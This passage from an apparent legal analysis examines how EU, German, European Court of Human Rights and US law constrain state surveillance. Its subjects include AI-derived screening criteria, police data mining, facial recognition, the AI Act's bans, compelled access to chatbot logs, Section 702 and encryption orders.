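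A unit could still lawfully use AI to develop criteria. A model could search past cases and propose rules, officials would check, change and approve them, and an ordinary program would then apply them. This satisfies paragraph 194, because people determine the criteria and anyone can read them. But it gives up much of what makes an agent useful, so governments are likely to press for the narrow reading.

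In paragraph 194, the Court interprets a directive about airline passengers, so the paragraph does not directly cover phone records, camera footage or police files. But the Court used similar words, "pre-established models and criteria", in *La Quadrature du Net*, which gives a claimant a good argument for extending the rule to telecoms data.

### What better accuracy would change

Duroy and Scheinin's arithmetic on bulk interception can also show what a more accurate system would change. Suppose a country of 60 million people contains 600 real targets, and a system detects 99 percent of them, or 594 people. Three false alarm rates give very different results.

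| False alarm rate | Innocent people flagged | Targets flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 60,000 | 594 | about 1% |
| 0.005% | about 3,000 | 594 | about 17% |
| 0.001% | about 600 | 594 | about 50% |

Even if a system wrongly flags only 0.005 percent of innocent people, about five out of six of the people it flags are innocent, the same proportion of errors that the Court cited for passenger matches. Thönnes and Vavoula criticise the Court for never addressing this problem, although the parties raised it at the hearing, and for not saying how many false positives would be too many.

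Better AI could greatly reduce the number of errors, which would weaken some of the Court's objections. If reviewing an alert takes an hour, 60,000 alerts would occupy about 36 people for a year, at 1,700 working hours each. The 1,200 alerts at the lowest rate would take one person about eight months. Reviewers would then have time to consider each alert properly, making the human verification the Court insists on realistic. Surveillance would also be easier to defend as proportionate, because the state would gain more security for each innocent person it investigated. But reviewers who find the software right half the time may question it less than those who find it nearly always wrong.

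An agency would first have to show that its system is that accurate. Even if a system caught every known terrorist in a test, the test would need to include about 300 of them to support a detection rate of 99 percent with the usual statistical confidence. Few countries have that many recent, comparable cases, and the cases they have are people who were caught, who may differ from those who were not. Repeated scans also produce more false alarms. A weekly scan with a false alarm rate of 0.001 percent could flag about 31,000 innocent people in a year if it flagged different people each time. In practice it would probably flag many of the same people again, so fewer people would be affected but some would be flagged repeatedly.

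Other objections do not depend on accuracy. The Court counted the French scan as a serious interference because it covered everyone, including people with no link to terrorism. A perfect algorithm would still cover everyone, and its use would still require a serious threat and a time limit. A criterion that puts people at a disadvantage because of their religion or ethnic origin is unlawful even if it improves the predictions. A passenger has the right to contest a match in court however rarely the software is wrong.

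Accuracy also does not ensure that the state is looking for the right people. Software that reliably finds terrorists in travel or phone records could find the organisers of a protest movement just as reliably if officials changed the criteria. Limits on purpose, the requirement of reasonable suspicion and independent control over the criteria protect against this. These safeguards matter more as the software improves, because a more accurate system is more useful to an abusive government.

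### Germany's judgment on police data mining

Police analysis of files they already hold raises a different problem from screening a whole population, because the police obtained each file lawfully for an earlier purpose. On 16 February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled against Hesse and Hamburg, applying the right to informational self-determination, which protects people's control over the use of their data. The court had derived this right from the constitution in 1983. Hesse had used its Palantir software, called hessenDATA, since 2017, while Hamburg had not yet used its similar power.

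The German judges held that linking files can produce new knowledge about a person, so the analysis is a separate intrusion from the collection. How serious the intrusion is depends on the kind and amount of data and on the method. A search for known connections between two suspects is less serious than an open search through the files of victims, witnesses and bystanders for patterns nobody had thought of. Using software to rate how dangerous a person is counts as especially serious.

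The law may allow serious intrusions of this kind only to protect particularly important interests, such as life, liberty or the security of the state, and only when there are specific signs of a danger to them. Legislators can set a lower threshold if they restrict the data and the methods enough to make the intrusion less serious. The laws in Hesse and Hamburg allowed almost unlimited analysis to prevent listed crimes, without requiring such signs. The court declared the Hamburg provision void at once and let Hesse keep using its own, with restrictions, until the end of September 2023.

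The court did not ban self-learning systems, but police may use them only with special procedural safeguards that make up for their reduced traceability. It observed that these systems can go beyond the patterns that officers know, refining them or creating new ones, and that their results may become harder to trace as the system moves away from its original programming. The state could then lose control of the tool. The judges also mentioned the danger of discriminatory algorithms and, where the software comes from private companies or other countries, of hidden manipulation or access to the data.

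The German approach is more flexible than paragraph 194 because its conditions depend on how intrusive a system is. The police could use a frozen classifier that sorts burglary reports by method under a fairly low threshold. A language model agent with access to all police files would probably count as one of the most serious forms of analysis, because it can combine any data in ways that the officer did not specify. The police could then use it only when there were specific signs of a danger to life or something comparable, and with safeguards that the court did not spell out.

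Several German states have passed laws on police data analysis since the judgment. Hesse amended its law in the summer of 2023 and kept the software. In Bavaria, a law giving police a legal basis for a Palantir-based platform called VeRA took effect in August 2024. Baden-Württemberg's parliament passed its law in November 2025, after the state's police had already signed a contract for the software. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, the civil rights group behind the complaints against Hesse and Hamburg, also challenged North Rhine-Westphalia's law in October 2022 and Bavaria's in July 2025. It objects that Bavarian police can analyse the data of people who are not suspected of anything, such as witnesses and victims, and can do so before there is a sufficiently concrete danger.

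These disputes are partly about who decides what the software may do. The Constitutional Court requires parliaments to set the basic limits on data and methods themselves, but lets the authorities work out the details in published rules. A supplier can add an AI assistant to an existing platform through an ordinary software update, so if a state's law describes the permitted methods only in general terms, the police could move from simple searches to an AI agent without a vote in parliament.

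## Police use of biometrics and facial recognition

Facial recognition software helps police identify unknown people in photographs or video. It converts a face into a set of numbers, called a template, and compares it with templates made from pictures of people the police can already name. A search can therefore identify only people whose faces are in a database, and much of the law concerns how faces are added to these databases.

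### Strict necessity for sensitive data

Article 10 of the Law Enforcement Directive protects data that reveal, for example, someone's ethnic origin, religion, political opinions or health. It also covers genetic and biometric data. Biometric data result from technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural features and can uniquely identify that person. According to eucrim's *ECJ Clarifies Limits on Police Collection of Suspects' Biometrics*, the Court of Justice counts fingerprints and photographs as biometric data when police use them for unique identification.

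Police may process biometric data only where strictly necessary and with appropriate safeguards. The processing must also be authorised by law, protect someone's vital interests, or involve data that the person has "manifestly made public". Strict necessity applies in all three cases, so a government cannot justify scanning a crowd just by pointing out that people showed their faces in the street.

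In *JH v Policejní prezidium* (2025), the Court of Justice explained that police must have a specific aim, because a general objective such as fighting crime would justify almost anything. They must be unable to achieve that aim just as effectively with less sensitive data, and the aim must be important enough, which depends partly on how serious the crime is. Before taking biometric data from a suspect for future identification, police must also consider the circumstances of the alleged offence, any link to other proceedings, and the person's criminal record or profile.

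Police must also take no more data than they need. For DNA, the Court suggested using only parts of the genome not known to reveal ethnicity or genetic disease. MediaLaws' *Case C-57/23 (Policejní presidium)* objects that the Court gave no justification for this idea, which its Advocate General had not mentioned. The idea is hard to apply to photographs, since a face shows a person's approximate age and often their ethnic origin.

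In a study of police data collection in Bulgaria, Nikiforov (2024) found that the Directive left unclear how much data police may collect and how far courts must review their decisions. The Court of Justice has since partly answered these questions in two judgments, issued four months apart, that seem at first to contradict each other.

### The Czech and French cases

In January 2016 Czech police questioned an official who, as deputy minister, had used his influence to win a subsidy for an association that did not qualify for it. He objected, but they took his fingerprints, photographed him and swabbed his cheek for a DNA profile. He later received a suspended sentence. A Prague court ordered the police to erase the data, partly because he had no previous convictions and was unlikely to reoffend. The police appealed, and the Czech Supreme Administrative Court referred the case to the Court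 of Justice.

The French case, *Comdribus*, began with a climate demonstration in Paris in May 2020. Police detained a protester, known as HW, for organising it without notice. eucrim reports that he told them who he was but refused to let them take his fingerprints and photograph. A court acquitted him of the organising charge but fined him €300 for the refusal, which is a separate offence in France. The Court of Justice ruled on the case on 19 March 2026 (*Monthly Case Law Digest March 2026*, 2026).

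| | Czech case, November 2025 | *Comdribus*, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose data the law lets police take | People accused or suspected of an intentional offence | People reasonably suspected of any offence |
| What the Court accepted | "Indiscriminate" collection from this group; storage with no maximum period | A penalty for refusing, even without a conviction for the original offence |
| Conditions | Police must meet the strict necessity test; regular reviews of whether to keep the data | Police must assess each case and give reasons; the penalty must be proportionate |
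| What the Court rejected | Keeping data after a review finds that storage is no longer strictly necessary | Systematic collection from every suspect |

The two rulings can be reconciled. A law may make a large group of people eligible for fingerprinting, but the police must still decide whether it is strictly necessary for each person. MediaLaws reads the Czech judgment this way and stresses that the Czech law allows police to take the data but does not require it. This is hard to see because the Court in *Comdribus* called the practice it condemned "indiscriminate".

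The outcomes also depend on how police apply the statute, not only on its wording. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Court of Justice of the European Union condemns France’s police profiling practices*, the French government also argued that its officers had discretion, and the Court told the Paris judges to look at how the police use it in practice. By the same standard, the Czech law would fail if Czech police took a swab from everyone they questioned. It survived because Czech courts require officers to weigh the suspect's record and the seriousness of the offence before taking a sample.

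The Court's rulings still differ on when the police must explain themselves. The Czech police use unpublished internal rules to decide how long to keep data, and the Court accepted this as long as they can prove strict necessity if someone sues. In *Comdribus*, which concerned collection, it held that a later court hearing cannot make up for the lack of a duty to give reasons in each case. The reasons may be brief, but without them a suspect cannot tell whether it is worth going to court. HW, the suspect in that case, had already identified himself, so the police would have needed some other reason for wanting his fingerprints.

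Wahl (2026) points out in *ECJ*, a note on the Czech judgment, that the Court demanded less of legislators than its Advocate General, who wanted national legislation to require the police to assess strict necessity in each case. *Comdribus* is closer to the Advocate General's position.

Storage matters most for facial recognition, because software can search a photograph for as long as the police keep it. Czech law requires a review at least every three years, and the Court left it to Czech judges to decide whether that is often enough. It also held that police must review a file within a reasonable time when the person's criminal status changes. An acquittal would be one such change.

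La Quadrature du Net counts 9 million photographs in the French criminal records database, which police may search with facial recognition, and wants the state to delete millions of them. In *Comdribus*, the Court left the Paris judges to check whether French law makes the collection of biometric data automatic, so the group overstates the judgment when it presents it as a condemnation of that law. Still, the law will be hard to defend if, as the group reports, officers never explain why they photograph someone. eucrim expects the ruling to affect other countries, because police in many of them routinely take biometric data after an arrest.

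### Glukhin and the Moscow metro

The European Court of Human Rights ruled on a facial recognition search in *Glukhin v. Russia* in July 2023. In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin had travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing prison over peaceful protests. Police found pictures of Glukhin on a public Telegram channel, identified him, and arrested him in the metro a week after his protest. A court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to give notice of a one-man demonstration.

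The police had kept no official record of using facial recognition, and Russian law did not require one. Glukhin said officers had told him that the metro's cameras had recognised him. The government did not expressly deny this, and the European Court of Human Rights could see no other explanation for how quickly the police had found him. It therefore accepted that they had used the technology twice, first to identify him from the Telegram pictures and then to locate him in the metro.

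The judges unanimously found violations of his rights to private life and freedom of expression. They called the measures particularly intrusive and noted that his offence was minor and he had endangered nobody. They warned that using the technology against peaceful protesters could discourage others from protesting. They said live facial recognition needs the highest level of justification, but held that identifying him afterwards from the Telegram pictures was also unjustified.

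The court considered only whether Russia could justify using facial recognition on this man, and expressly declined to decide whether the Convention allows the technology in general. It had strong doubts about the quality of Russian law but based its conclusion on necessity. The judgment therefore strongly protects peaceful protesters but gives much less guidance on other uses, such as searching for a robber. The court called for detailed rules and strong safeguards but did not list them, as it had in the bulk interception judgments.

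### Four bans in the AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain uses of AI, and four of the bans restrict how a state could monitor or control people. These bans do not apply to systems that intelligence agencies use exclusively for national security.

| Practice | What the Act bans | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time remote biometric identification | Police use in publicly accessible spaces | Searches for certain victims and missing people; preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; finding suspects in listed serious crimes |
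| Face databases | AI that builds or expands them by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage | Targeted collection; databases from other sources, such as arrests |
| Social scoring | Scoring people over time on their behaviour or personal characteristics, if this leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated context | Lawful assessments for a specific purpose, such as choosing tax returns to audit |
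| Crime prediction | Predicting that a person will offend based solely on profiling or personality traits | Supporting a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime; predictions about places |

The exceptions for real-time identification apply only in countries that have passed a law allowing them. Police there may look only for specific people, and a court or independent administrative authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop and delete the results. A serious crime qualifies only if it is on the Act's list and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

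The word "solely" weakens the ban on crime prediction. If a police force adds other information to the profile, such as a past arrest, it can argue that the ban no longer applies. The system would then be "high-risk", which the Act regulates but does not ban. The scraping ban covers AI that builds a database, but does not clearly cover a police force that searches one a company has already built by scraping. That force would still have to show strict necessity under Article 10 of the Directive, which would be difficult when most people in the database are not suspected of anything.

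### What applies in late 2026, and who enforces it

The eight original bans have applied since 2 February 2025. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 but left the four bans in the table unchanged. It added two bans, on AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent and on AI that makes child sexual abuse material, which took effect on 2 December 2026.

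The amendments delayed the rules for high-risk systems, which include most police uses of biometrics that the Act does not ban. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, because the technical standards that suppliers need were not ready. Cooley also lists August 2030 as the deadline for systems meant for public authorities. Under Article 111, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, that deadline covers systems already on the market or in use before the rules start to apply. A police force that installs a system in November 2027 could therefore have almost three more years to comply, unless the design changes significantly. Large EU databases, including those for borders and visas, have until the end of 2030 if they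 were running before August 2027.

National market surveillance authorities enforce the bans, and the amendments left oversight of law enforcement uses with them rather than with the EU's AI Office. For police biometrics, a state must assign enforcement to its data protection authority or to a body with similar guarantees of independence. Police must also notify these authorities each time they use real-time identification. The maximum fine for breaking a ban is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments. Those figures suit companies better than police forces. Each member state decides whether its public bodies can be fined at all. A court order requiring police to erase the data may help a wrongly identified person more than a fine would.

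### Searching protest footage the next day

Suppose 5,000 people march through an EU capital without giving notice, and one of them smashes a shop window. The next day, the police use facial recognition software to compare footage of the march with a database of 9 million photographs, the size of the French police database.

The AI Act's ban on real-time identification does not apply when police search footage days after it was filmed. Identification is real-time if the system captures faces, compares them and identifies people "without a significant delay". The definition includes short delays, so police cannot avoid the ban by waiting ten minutes to run the search. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a delay as significant at least once the person has probably left the place where the camera filmed them.

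If the police had run the same search on Saturday during the march, they would have needed one of the exceptions. The list of serious crimes does not include marching without notice or breaking a window. It does include sabotage, so a government hostile to the marchers might accuse some of them of that, and the authority approving the search would have to recognize the accusation as a pretext.

The Act will require police to get approval within 48 hours when they search older footage for a particular suspect or convicted person. It will exempt the first identification of a potential suspect based on facts directly linked to the offence, which probably covers the window-breaker. It will also forbid untargeted searches with no link to a crime. These are high-risk rules, so none of them applies yet in December 2026.

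The remaining limit is the Law Enforcement Directive, which has applied since 2018. A search for the window-breaker has a specific aim and concerns a specific offence. The police would still have to show that witnesses or ordinary camera work could not identify him just as effectively, and a judge might find the damage too minor to justify the search. A search for all 5,000 marchers should fail, because most of them did nothing worse than join an undeclared march. Under *Comdribus*, even reasonable suspicion does not by itself make collecting biometric data strictly necessary. The results would also reveal the marchers' political opinions, which Article 10 protects separately. In *Glukhin*, the European Court of Human Rights likewise objected to identifying a peaceful protester from pictures taken earlier.

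Such a search would also produce many errors, because the software compares every face with every photograph. If it wrongly matches one pair in a million, each marcher's face will match about nine strangers in the database, or about 45,000 wrong matches in all. Better software that wrongly matches one pair in 100 million would still produce about 450, and the number grows with the size of the database.

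The marchers could also challenge the database. In the Czech judgment, the Court of Justice held that police may not process data collected without a legitimate purpose. If a marcher's photograph came from an earlier arrest where officers routinely photographed everyone, the match depends on a picture the police should not have. The judgments do not settle whether a criminal court must then exclude the evidence. If the police add the unmatched faces to their database for future searches, they may also break the ban on scraping CCTV footage, though they could argue that film from an officer's camera is not CCTV.

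The AI Act thus treats a live search as a banned practice but, for now, leaves the same search to older law if police run it the next day. Its preamble justifies the stricter treatment of real-time use on the grounds that it affects people immediately and leaves limited chance to check or correct a result. That reasoning makes sense when a wrong match could lead to an arrest minutes later. It is weaker for protests, which people may avoid because they fear a letter from the police the following week. The distinction between live and later searches is even less useful when software can search a whole day's footage overnight.

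A protester may never learn that police searched for them using facial recognition unless the search leads to a charge. The EU's Law Enforcement Directive requires police systems to log when officers consult or combine data, so a record of the search should exist. The applicant in Glukhin v. Russia had no such record. If the police refuse to say whether they searched for someone, that person can ask the data protection authority to check whether the processing was lawful.

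## When governments compel companies to hand over data or change their systems

The police in the example above filmed the march themselves and searched their own database, but companies hold most of what a government might want to know about people. Laws on compelled access let officials order a company to hand over data, help with ongoing monitoring or change its product. These orders often forbid the company from telling the customer.

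Governments have recently begun to demand data from AI companies too. These companies can hold more revealing data than a phone company, because people describe their illnesses, debts and political plans to chatbots.

| Order | What it could reach at an AI company | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over stored data | Chat logs, the chatbot's memory of a user, uploaded files, payment details | US warrants to OpenAI and xAI |
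| Assist continuing monitoring | Every new conversation, and whatever an agent reads in the email or calendar it can open | Directives under Section 702 |
| Alter the product | Deletion settings, encryption, the assistant's own instructions | Britain's secret order to Apple |

As far as is publicly known, the only orders police and intelligence agencies have given AI companies are to hand over data. The evidence on the other two kinds of order comes from phone, cloud and messaging companies. A government may also demand the model itself, which raises separate questions about control of AI.

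### What police have asked AI companies for

In 2025 a US court unsealed the first known federal warrant for ChatGPT data. Agents were looking for the administrator of several child abuse sites, who had told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT and shared some prompts and replies. In *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, Pfefferkorn (2025) describes how the government used those prompts and replies to make OpenAI find the account. The government also asked for the user's other conversations, name, address and payment data, and OpenAI sent a spreadsheet.

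Investigators normally use a warrant to look for evidence about a suspect, but they used this one to identify a person from a piece of text, which lawyers call a reverse warrant. The text was so specific that it could only match one account, and Pfefferkorn considers the request properly limited. But a company that can find one account this way can presumably also list everyone who asked how to join a particular protest. Google's experience suggests that such requests could become common. Police began asking it for every phone that had been near a given place, and these requests grew to more than a quarter of its US warrants before Google changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer answer them.

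The FBI has also obtained a known suspect's prompts from xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) argues that US law requires a warrant for both prompts and replies. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 protects the contents of electronic communications, and US courts have long applied such laws to exchanges between a person and a website. The OpenAI warrant application cited the act, though Pfefferkorn acknowledges that the agent may have copied the citation from a template. OpenAI's policy is to release content only in response to a warrant or its equivalent. xAI's policy is vaguer and mentions subpoenas, which usually need no judge's approval.

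The companies publish half-yearly figures that separate content (prompts, replies and files) from other data such as names and payment records. The table combines OpenAI's reports for late 2024 and late 2025, the 2026 figures on its *Trust & transparency* page and a report by Anthropic.

| Company and period | Requests for content | Requests for other data | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
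| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 13 | 57 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 75 | 224 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 2 | 20 | 0 |

Government requests to OpenAI for user data grew about elevenfold in eighteen months, but they remain few for a company with hundreds of millions of users. In late 2025 it handed over data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests, covering 84 accounts. Anthropic complied with both of its content requests but provided data for only 7 of the other 20 requests it received. These figures don't show how much data each request yielded, and a single account can contain years of conversations. A chatbot that remembers more about its user is more useful, but it also leaves the company with a fuller record.

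The table omits US national security orders because companies may report them only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported 0 to 249 orders affecting 0 to 249 accounts in the second half of 2025. Anthropic reported 0 to 99 for 2024.

A company cannot hand over data it does not have. When a US grand jury subpoenaed the messaging service Signal in October 2026, Signal could supply only the time when the account was created and the date of its last connection. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers cannot easily copy Signal's design, because the model has to process the prompt to answer it. The company can still delete the conversation afterwards, unless a court forbids it. In a copyright case brought by news organisations, a US judge ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to keep all ChatGPT logs indefinitely, including chats that users had deleted. Two users tried to intervene and failed (Belanger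 2025, *Judge denies creating “mass surveillance program” harming all ChatGPT users*). The duty to keep new logs ended that September. If a European government ordered the same for its police, the order would probably violate the essence of the right to privacy, because it would cover the content of everyone's conversations.

### How Section 702 works

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, in force from 2008, let American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from companies in the United States. Every year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submitted certifications to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that described the kinds of intelligence they wanted and the procedures for choosing targets, handling data and searching it. The court, whose eleven members are federal judges, could approve the certifications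 for up to a year but did not approve individual targets, as the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains.

Analysts then chose targets and recorded why they believed each selector, such as an email address, belonged to a foreigner abroad who was likely to have or receive foreign intelligence. The government sent the provider a directive, and the provider had to help. A provider could challenge the directive in the same court, and the court could punish a refusal as contempt.

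The yearly review led to changes in at least one recent case. In February 2025 the court refused a new certification on drug trafficking because two agencies' procedures left out a stricter standard for information about Americans, and it approved an amended version in April. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which describes the case (ODNI, 2026), also stresses that Section 702 does not permit bulk collection. Analysts must choose each target, but a target need not be suspected of wrongdoing, because foreign intelligence includes information that relates to the conduct of US foreign affairs. A European trade official or a well-connected academic could be a target.

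*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a summary by the anoni.net community, gives an estimate of 349,823 Section 702 targets in 2025. ODNI counted 606 targets that year under the parts of FISA that require an individual court order based on probable cause, the standard of evidence for a criminal warrant.

In 2024 Congress widened the definition of a provider to include any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, except for places such as hotels, homes and restaurants. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, told Congress that the government could now compel help from "a dizzying range" of companies and organisations. The change probably makes little difference to OpenAI or Anthropic, because the old definition used terms from the Stored Communications Act and, if Pfefferkorn is right, AI companies already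 count as providers under that act. It has more effect on companies that support AI services, such as the owner of a data centre where a small firm runs an open-weight model for its clients.

If a target signed up to a chatbot with an email address the agency knows, a directive could give the agency that person's conversations as they happen. If the target had also connected an AI agent to an inbox or a company's files, the record of the agent's work could include everything the agent had read there. The agency would then receive documents from services it had sent no directive to.

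### The lapse of June 2026

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reported that day that Democrats had opposed an extension after President Trump chose Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies. Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) describes Pulte as a loyalist mortgage official.

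Collection under Section 702 continues even though the law is no longer in force. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders and directives remain valid until they expire, and that the FISA court can still enforce them. The court reportedly approved a one-year certification in March, so collection can go on until 17 March 2027. A company that refused to comply on the ground that the law no longer exists would face an unfavorable precedent, because in 2008 the court rejected a similar argument about an earlier law. If Congress does nothing by March, the government will generally need a separate order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and it could hardly do that for hundreds of thousands of people.

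The government says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702, and in November three senior officials warned that delay would endanger lives. House Intelligence Committee Democrats describe the targets as spies, terrorists, weapons proliferators, cartel leaders and hackers. The 60 percent figure shows how heavily the agencies use the programme, but not how much of the same intelligence they would get from individual orders, which Congress would need to know.

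The main dispute concerns Americans whose messages the agencies collect because they were in contact with a target. The FBI searched the data for Americans 119,383 times in 2022, but 5,518 times in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025, after it tightened its procedures and Congress wrote some of them into law. In February 2025 a federal court became the first to hold that such searches generally need a warrant. An appeal is pending, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*. In a letter described in Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026), a coalition asks congressional leaders not to renew the programme through the annual defence bill. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, expects the Democratic majority in the new Congress to be more likely to reform it. The senior Democrats on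 the two intelligence committees want to renew it before that Congress meets, while Senator Ron Wyden wants major reforms first. On 18 November it was unsettled whether the defence bill would include an extension.

The proposed warrant requirement for Section 702 would do little for Europeans, because it protects only Americans. One Senate bill would also narrow the definition of a provider, which would help everyone a little. The Court of Justice of the European Union set out its own objections to Section 702 in a 2020 judgment on data transfers.

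### Conflicting duties across borders

In 2013 US prosecutors got a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and an appeals court agreed that the warrant did not cover emails stored in Ireland. Congress responded in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires providers subject to US jurisdiction to hand over data in their possession, custody or control, wherever they store it. The act also allows the US to make agreements with other countries that let each country's police send orders directly to the other's companies. Britain's agreement took effect in 2022 and Australia's in 2024.

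Under Article 48 of the GDPR, however, a foreign court's order to transfer personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty, though the GDPR may allow the transfer on other grounds. To get data held in Ireland under such a treaty, American prosecutors ask the Irish authorities for help, and an Irish judge issues the order. This can take months, and the delay was a major argument for the CLOUD Act.

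Suppose American prosecutors want the chat logs of a German ChatGPT user. Under OpenAI's policy (2026), an Irish subsidiary serves people in the European Economic Area, and foreign police must normally use government-to-government channels. That policy does not bind an American judge. If the judge finds that the US parent company controls the logs, the parent must produce them or risk contempt. If the Irish subsidiary sends them without a legal ground under the GDPR, the Irish regulator can fine it up to 4 percent of worldwide turnover. The CLOUD Act lets a provider ask the judge to cancel an order that would break another country's law, but only if that country has an agreement with the United States. The EU and the United States began negotiating one in 2019 but had not concluded it by the end of 2025. Without an agreement, the company must hope that the judge gives weight to European interests,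 or rely on one of the GDPR's exceptions, which European regulators interpret narrowly.

Under the EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since August 2026, a judge in one member state can order a provider in another to produce stored data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. For content and most traffic data, the offence must generally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. The authorities in the provider's country usually receive a copy of an order for these types of data and can refuse it, for instance because it would manifestly breach a fundamental right. A provider can also object that compliance would break a non-EU country's law. Such objections could be common, since the US Stored Communications Act forbids American providers to give content directly to foreign governments unless an agreement allows it.

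It is unclear whether the Regulation covers chatbots. It applies to services that let users communicate with each other, or for which storing users' data is a "defining component". A chatbot probably qualifies if it keeps years of conversations and uploaded files, but probably does not if it deletes everything after replying, in which case its provider would have little data to hand over anyway.

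### The ban on handing everything to an agency

The orders described so far concern particular people, but British ministers used a 1984 telecommunications act to secretly direct phone and internet companies to give the intelligence agencies everyone's traffic and location data. The government admitted the practice only in 2015.

In *Privacy International*, the Court of Justice held that EU law forbids a state to require general and indiscriminate transmission of traffic and location data to its agencies, even to protect national security. The rule on storage is less strict, and a state facing a serious threat may order companies to keep everyone's data. When companies keep the data, an agency still has to request particular records, and a court or independent body can refuse. After a bulk transfer, the agency already has all the records, and its analysts can search them without outside approval.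 The Court therefore required objective criteria for when an agency may obtain someone's data.

The judgment concerned phone and internet records under the ePrivacy Directive, which covers services that carry messages between people. A chatbot conversation involves only one person, so the Directive may not apply. The GDPR does apply, and the Court has interpreted the GDPR's exception for security measures in line with the Directive. An order to copy all chat logs to an agency should therefore fail too, especially as the logs contain the content of conversations. Asking for a short profile of each user's opinions and contacts instead of the logs should make no difference, because the company would then be doing the agency's analysis for it.

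The *Privacy International* judgment does not prevent an agency from ordering a company to hand over data from thousands of accounts that meet some criterion, such as those of everyone who wrote to a chatbot about a banned organisation. Such an order is formally selective, but whether it is lawful depends on how closely the criterion connects each user to a threat, and on whether an independent body checks that connection before the company searches its logs.

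### Orders to weaken encryption

A warrant is of little use against end-to-end encryption, where only the sender and the recipient hold the keys. Governments argue that companies should not be allowed to design products that put terrorists and child abusers beyond the reach of a lawful order. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order for Apple to write software that would help unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone. Apple fought it, and the government dropped the case after finding another way in.

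In 2017 Russia's security service made a similar demand of the messaging service Telegram, ordering it to supply information for decrypting the messages of six users suspected of terrorism-related activities. Telegram refused, saying it could not comply without weakening encryption for everyone using the same feature. Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user but not one of the six, took the matter to the European Court of Human Rights. Russian law also required messaging services to keep everyone's communications data for a year and their content for six months, and to give the security services access.

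In February 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously in *Podchasov v. Russia* that Russia had violated the right to private life by requiring messaging services to store users' communications, give the security services access to them and decrypt them on request. The court accepted Telegram's argument that it could not decrypt some users' end-to-end encrypted messages without weakening encryption for everyone. Because police had other ways to investigate that would not do this, the court found the duty to decrypt disproportionate.

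Britain's order to Apple resembles the Russian one in its technical effect. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets a minister, with a judicial commissioner's approval, require a company to maintain the ability to provide data. The recipient may not reveal that such an order exists. In February 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that the government had ordered Apple to make encrypted cloud backups accessible, including those of users outside Britain. Two weeks later Apple stopped offering users in Britain the optional setting that gives them sole control of the keys to most of their cloud data. Apple also brought a case before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which in April refused the government's request to keep the existence of the case secret. In August the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had dropped its demand. The *Financial Times* reported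 in October that Britain had issued a new order in September, limited to British users.

The British government's defence is that such an order does not itself give access to data, because police and agencies still need a warrant for each person's data. This differs from Russia, where officers could reach messages without showing the provider any authorisation. But it doesn't answer the objection about other users. Once Apple can open one British suspect's backups, it can open everyone's, and anyone who breaks into Apple's systems may be able to do the same. Limiting the order to Britain exposes fewer people, but almost none of them are suspects.

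### Does *Podchasov* reveal an inviolable core?

Duroy and Scheinin argue that *Podchasov* shows that Article 8 of the Convention protects an inviolable core of privacy, which states may not intrude on even for national security. If they are right, the judgment puts some kinds of surveillance off limits however good the safeguards, which the court declined to do for bulk interception.

In *Podchasov v. Russia*, the European Court of Human Rights found that the Russian law impaired the "very essence" of the right to private life. The Court of Justice of the European Union uses similar language for measures that no aim can justify. The European Court of Human Rights had not said this of the British or Swedish surveillance systems.

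The court found that the law impaired the essence of the right to private life in so far as it gave the authorities access to content "on a generalised basis and without sufficient safeguards". This qualification weakens the argument that the essence is inviolable, because safeguards could not make an intrusion on an inviolable core lawful. The wording leaves open that generalised access with sufficient safeguards might be acceptable, which is more or less what the Grand Chamber decided about bulk interception in 2021. A chamber of seven judges could not overrule that decision. The court also wrote that Russia had overstepped any acceptable margin of appreciation, which suggests that states have some margin. Its finding on encryption rests on proportionality and does not refer to the essence.

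So the judgment probably does not establish an inviolable core. But the court is willing to use the word, and a later Grand Chamber could build on that to establish one. Duroy and Scheinin hope it will do so in a Western European case.

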